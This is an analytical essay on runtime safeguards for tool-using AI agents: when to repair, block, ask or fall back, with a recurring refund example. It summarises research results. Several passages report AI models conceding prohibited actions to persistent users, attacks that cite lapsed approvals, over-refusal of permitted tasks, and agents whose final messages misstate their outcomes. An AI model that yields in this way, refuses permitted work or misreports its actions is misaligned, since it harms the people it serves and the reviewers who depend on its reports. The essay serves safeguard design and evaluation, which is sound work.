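With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, adding information that the next agent had ignored helped in 12 of 25 trials and harmed none. This repair had a utility of 0.48 − 0.13 − 0.25 = 0.10, so BRIDGE makes it. Asking the sender for information helped in only 8 of 52 trials and had a utility of −0.31, so BRIDGE does not ask.

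On 90 team tasks, BRIDGE raised DeepSeek's success rate from 63.3% to 75.6%. Repairing at every opportunity lowered it to 56.7%, and so did sending repairs without the check, although neither drop was statistically significant. GPT-5.6-Terra's success rate also rose, from 68.9% to 77.8%, but this gain is hard to explain because BRIDGE rewrote none of the messages at the 429 handoffs it monitored, and the paper reports no tokens used for repairing messages with that model.

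The 5% limit also gives less protection than it appears to. By the calculation used earlier for LEANGUARD's repairs, five trials without harm are compatible with a true harm rate of 45%. A safeguard that changes payments would need far more trials.

A safeguard also can't return to the original action when a repair fails, because that action broke a rule. It needs another response ready, especially if its repairs fail as often as projection did in Miller's simulation.

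### When to block

Blocking is the best choice when no altered version of the action would serve its purpose. For example, if an agent tries to cancel a ticket that does not qualify for cancellation, there is no partial cancellation to substitute.

Blocking can also raise task success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, even if the written policy forbids it. In 78% of the failures, the agent left the wrong data in the database and no tool reported an error.

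The researchers added four gates, short programs that compare a proposed change with the database and reject it if it breaks a particular rule. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a second set of runs, with three times as many attempts per task, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the agent solved in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. A forbidden change can make a task impossible to complete correctly, so blocking it gives the agent another chance.

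The gain was concentrated in the 26 tasks where a gate intervened, which supports this explanation. But the gates also returned a reason when they rejected a call, so some of the gain may come from that feedback. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers ran that test only once.

Reddy and colleagues counted a gate's block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the blocked change. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. They credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the gain, yet removing it from a set of five gates lowered success by only 2 points. The other gates may catch some of the same runs.

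Blocking fails when the agent can't find another way forward. In one task, the agent kept running into the same gate and failed all five attempts. Gates also add little when the tools already enforce the rules. In a test on eight retail tasks with such tools, success was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. A bug in the gates blocked some corrected calls that the tools would have accepted.

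A designer also has to decide what happens when a gate crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call through, which avoids unnecessary blocks but removes the protection. LEANGUARD denies the call, which seems the better choice for refunds.

A model's own refusal is less reliable than a block, because a persistent user may get the model to change its answer. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in long conversations with simulated users who adapted to the models' replies. GPT-5.6 Sol later gave in in 5% of the runs in which it had first refused a prohibited request, and Mistral Large 3 did so in 60%.

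Refusing too much is also a problem. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the prohibited action in only 4% of the attacks, but it needlessly refused 17% of permitted tasks. These figures are preliminary, and some are inconsistent. Llama-3.3-70B reportedly completed 97% of permitted tasks and needlessly refused 10%, but each run can have only one outcome, so the two rates should not add up to more than 100%.

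### When to ask

Asking suits changes that need someone's consent or depend on facts the system lacks. For example, only the customer knows whether card 2204 still works. The safeguard can also combine asking with repair by finding the nearest permitted refund and offering it: "I can refund $80 to the card ending in 2204. Shall I?" The customer can then decline a bad repair before it happens.

Asking fails when there is no time for an answer, or when requests come so often that people approve them without reading them. It also fails if the person asked has no authority to approve the change. The customer can accept a refund to card 2204 but can't waive the shop's rule about other cards. If a thief may have taken over the account, the question should go to an email address or phone number that was on the account before the suspected takeover.

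If the customer has approved a refund to card 7731 and the safeguard then changes the card to 2204, the approval does not cover the new refund. The customer agreed to a different card, and may have chosen it because card 2204 is closed. Even a change that looks harmless, such as reducing a payment from $70 to $40, can defeat the purpose of an approval if the person approved $70 to buy a train ticket and $40 does not buy one.

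LEANGUARD's single-use confirmations follow this principle, so a repaired call needs its own confirmation. Sankar and colleagues also tie each confirmation to a fingerprint of the data the permission depends on, so the confirmation becomes invalid if that data changes. Their proofs do not cover the step that turns a conversation into a formal confirmation, so a program could still record "fine, whatever" as approval of a refund the customer had not understood.

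Attackers can also use old approvals. One type of attack in BLINDSPOT cites an approval that has lapsed. The broader group of attacks that exploit permissions or stored data succeeded in 1% to 53% of runs, depending on the model.

A person can reduce the number of questions by approving a range of actions in advance. LEANGUARD's policies for the attack benchmark DTap include permissions that specify a destination, a maximum amount and a period of validity. Similarly, the customer could approve a refund of up to $80 today to any card on the account, which would cover the repair to card 2204. Some actions should still need a fresh approval. In the DTap policies, a sensitive change requires a confirmation less than ten minutes old.

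### When to fall back

A fallback is necessary when doing nothing is dangerous. Blocking a steering command does not stop a moving car, and an unconscious pilot can't answer a question. The fallback has to suit the situation, since stopping is usually safe in a car park but not on a railway crossing.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes a *minimal-authority safe default* for tool calls, which is the version of an action that commits the user to the least while preserving the intent. For example, "pay invoice" becomes a draft payment for approval, and "send email" becomes a saved draft. A contract fixes these pairs in advance so that the operator can't pick a convenient default later.

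Chen also puts a price on running the original action:

toll = risk of the action − risk of its safe default

The system runs an action only if a cautious estimate of its harm fits within the remaining risk budget, and then deducts that estimate from the budget. With a budget of 100, an action with an estimated harm of 30 would run and leave 70. If the next action had an estimated harm of 90, the system would block it, run its safe default instead or pass the decision to a human.

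Chen proves that if the estimates are high enough with a chosen probability, the total toll of the actions that run stays within the initial budget with the same probability. The paper contains no experiments. Getting reliable estimates would be the main difficulty for an agent with many tools.

In a companion paper, Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, applies the idea to databases, refunds and recorded retail and airline tasks. The safe default depends on the type of action:

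| Type of action | Safe default |
| --- | --- |
| Reading data, adding data, or a payment up to a fixed cap | The action itself |
| A reversible change to existing data | A record of what would change |
| An irreversible change, such as deleting a table | A log entry describing the proposal |
| A payment above the cap | A draft for human approval |
| A commitment to an outside party | A referral to a human |

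The risk budget at which the system released half of the agents' authority ranged from 289 to 6,457 across the four settings, a 22-fold difference. In a live database test with three models, the system prevented all losses when the budget was low. But it also refuses many actions at a low budget, so this result does not show that the agents could still do useful work.

These defaults don't replace the shop's rule. If the cap is $100 and the system classes the $80 refund as an ordinary payment, the safe default is to issue the refund, even to card 7731. A draft helps only if someone reads it. If nobody does, the customer's request is effectively blocked, and the customer isn't told.

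### Comparing costs without trading away a rule

An obvious policy is to choose the least burdensome response that prevents the harm. In BLINDSPOT, Asif and colleagues describe a way to test this. An evaluator returns to a saved point in a conversation and tries different interventions from a list of nine: allow the action, warn, check the policy, narrow the request, undo a change, ask for clarification, request approval, block, and escalate to a human. Narrowing the request is the closest to minimal repair. The evaluator records whether each intervention prevented the harm, how much of the task it preserved and how much burden it imposed, then selects the least burdensome safe one.

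A designer needs this comparison, but the paper reports no results from it and assigns no costs. It gives only a template and an example in which an agent requests approval instead of sharing a confidential report. The template also accepts estimated outcomes, which Asif and colleagues say they keep separate from outcomes observed by running the alternative.

Weighing harms against benefits can go wrong if a large benefit makes up for a broken rule. *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (Lavi, 2026) proposes a "Right-to-Act" test in which no benefit can offset a failed condition. Suppose the shop scores the refund from 0 to 1 on five signals, gives each a weight of 0.2 and approves any total of at least 0.75. The return is genuine, the amount is correct, the customer is long-standing and the model is confident, so these four signals each score 1. The card is wrong, so it scores 0.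 The total is 0.8, and the shop approves the refund. Lavi's test would not allow it, because the card condition failed.

Lavi proves that a weighted score and a set of required conditions are not equivalent in general. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would block this refund, but it would also block any refund with a zero on even one signal, in effect making every signal a required condition.

The safeguard can combine the two approaches by first discarding every response that fails a required condition and then picking the one with the lowest loss from the rest. Repair can pass the first step, because the refund to card 2204 is a new action that satisfies the card rule. Lavi's own responses to a failed condition are to defer the decision, escalate it or request information.

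Lavi's proposal has not been tested. Its main example is an imagined platform that is about to suspend an account without enough context. Waiting protects an innocent user but gives a real attacker more time, and the proposal has no way to weigh that harm. Strict conditions also make errors in the rules more harmful. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks, and under this approach no other evidence could have overruled it.

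For the $80 refund, a cautious shop would block the transfer to card 7731 and use a contact address already on the account to offer a refund to card 2204. If the customer declined or did not reply, the shop would save a draft for an employee. Given the costs assumed above, the shop could start making the repair automatically if its records later showed that fewer than 2.5% of customers declined the offer.

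### What the record needs to show

If the shop stores only the final refund, a reviewer can't see that the agent first tried to pay a different card. For each repair, the record should include:

| Entry | In the refund case | What a reviewer can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | $80 to card 7731 | What the agent tried to do, and where it got the card number |
| Failed rule and its version | Refunds only to cards on the account | Whether the rule was right and the safeguard applied it correctly |
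| Repair | $80 to card 2204 | Whether the new action serves the purpose |
| Distance and how the safeguard measured it | One field changed, amount unchanged | Whether a nearer permitted action existed |
| Approval | The customer, at 14:32, after seeing the amount and card 2204 | Whether the approval covers the repaired action |

If nobody approved the repair, the record should include that fact and the policy that allowed the safeguard to act alone. The customer should also get a short notice of the change, since they won't learn where to look for the money from an internal log.

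The safeguard and the tools should write this record, because an agent's own account is unreliable. When Asif and colleagues judged runs only by the agent's final message, they missed 22% of the unsafe outcomes and 18% of the needless refusals. When they combined automatic checks of the actions and data with a language-model judge, they missed 3% and 4%. These figures may overstate the combined method's accuracy, because the researchers measured them against labels from a fuller version of the same process.

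BLINDSPOT also stores a fingerprint of the data before and after each step, and records what changed. Nobody can edit earlier entries, and the evaluator replays each run to confirm that the fingerprints match. A shop could use the same method to detect a refund that differs from the logged repair. It should store only the last digits of each card number, so that the log does not become a target for thieves.

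Reviewers should look at blocked and repaired actions both individually and grouped by rule. A single mistaken baggage block might look like bad luck, but 40 mistaken blocks out of 42 mean the rule needs fixing.
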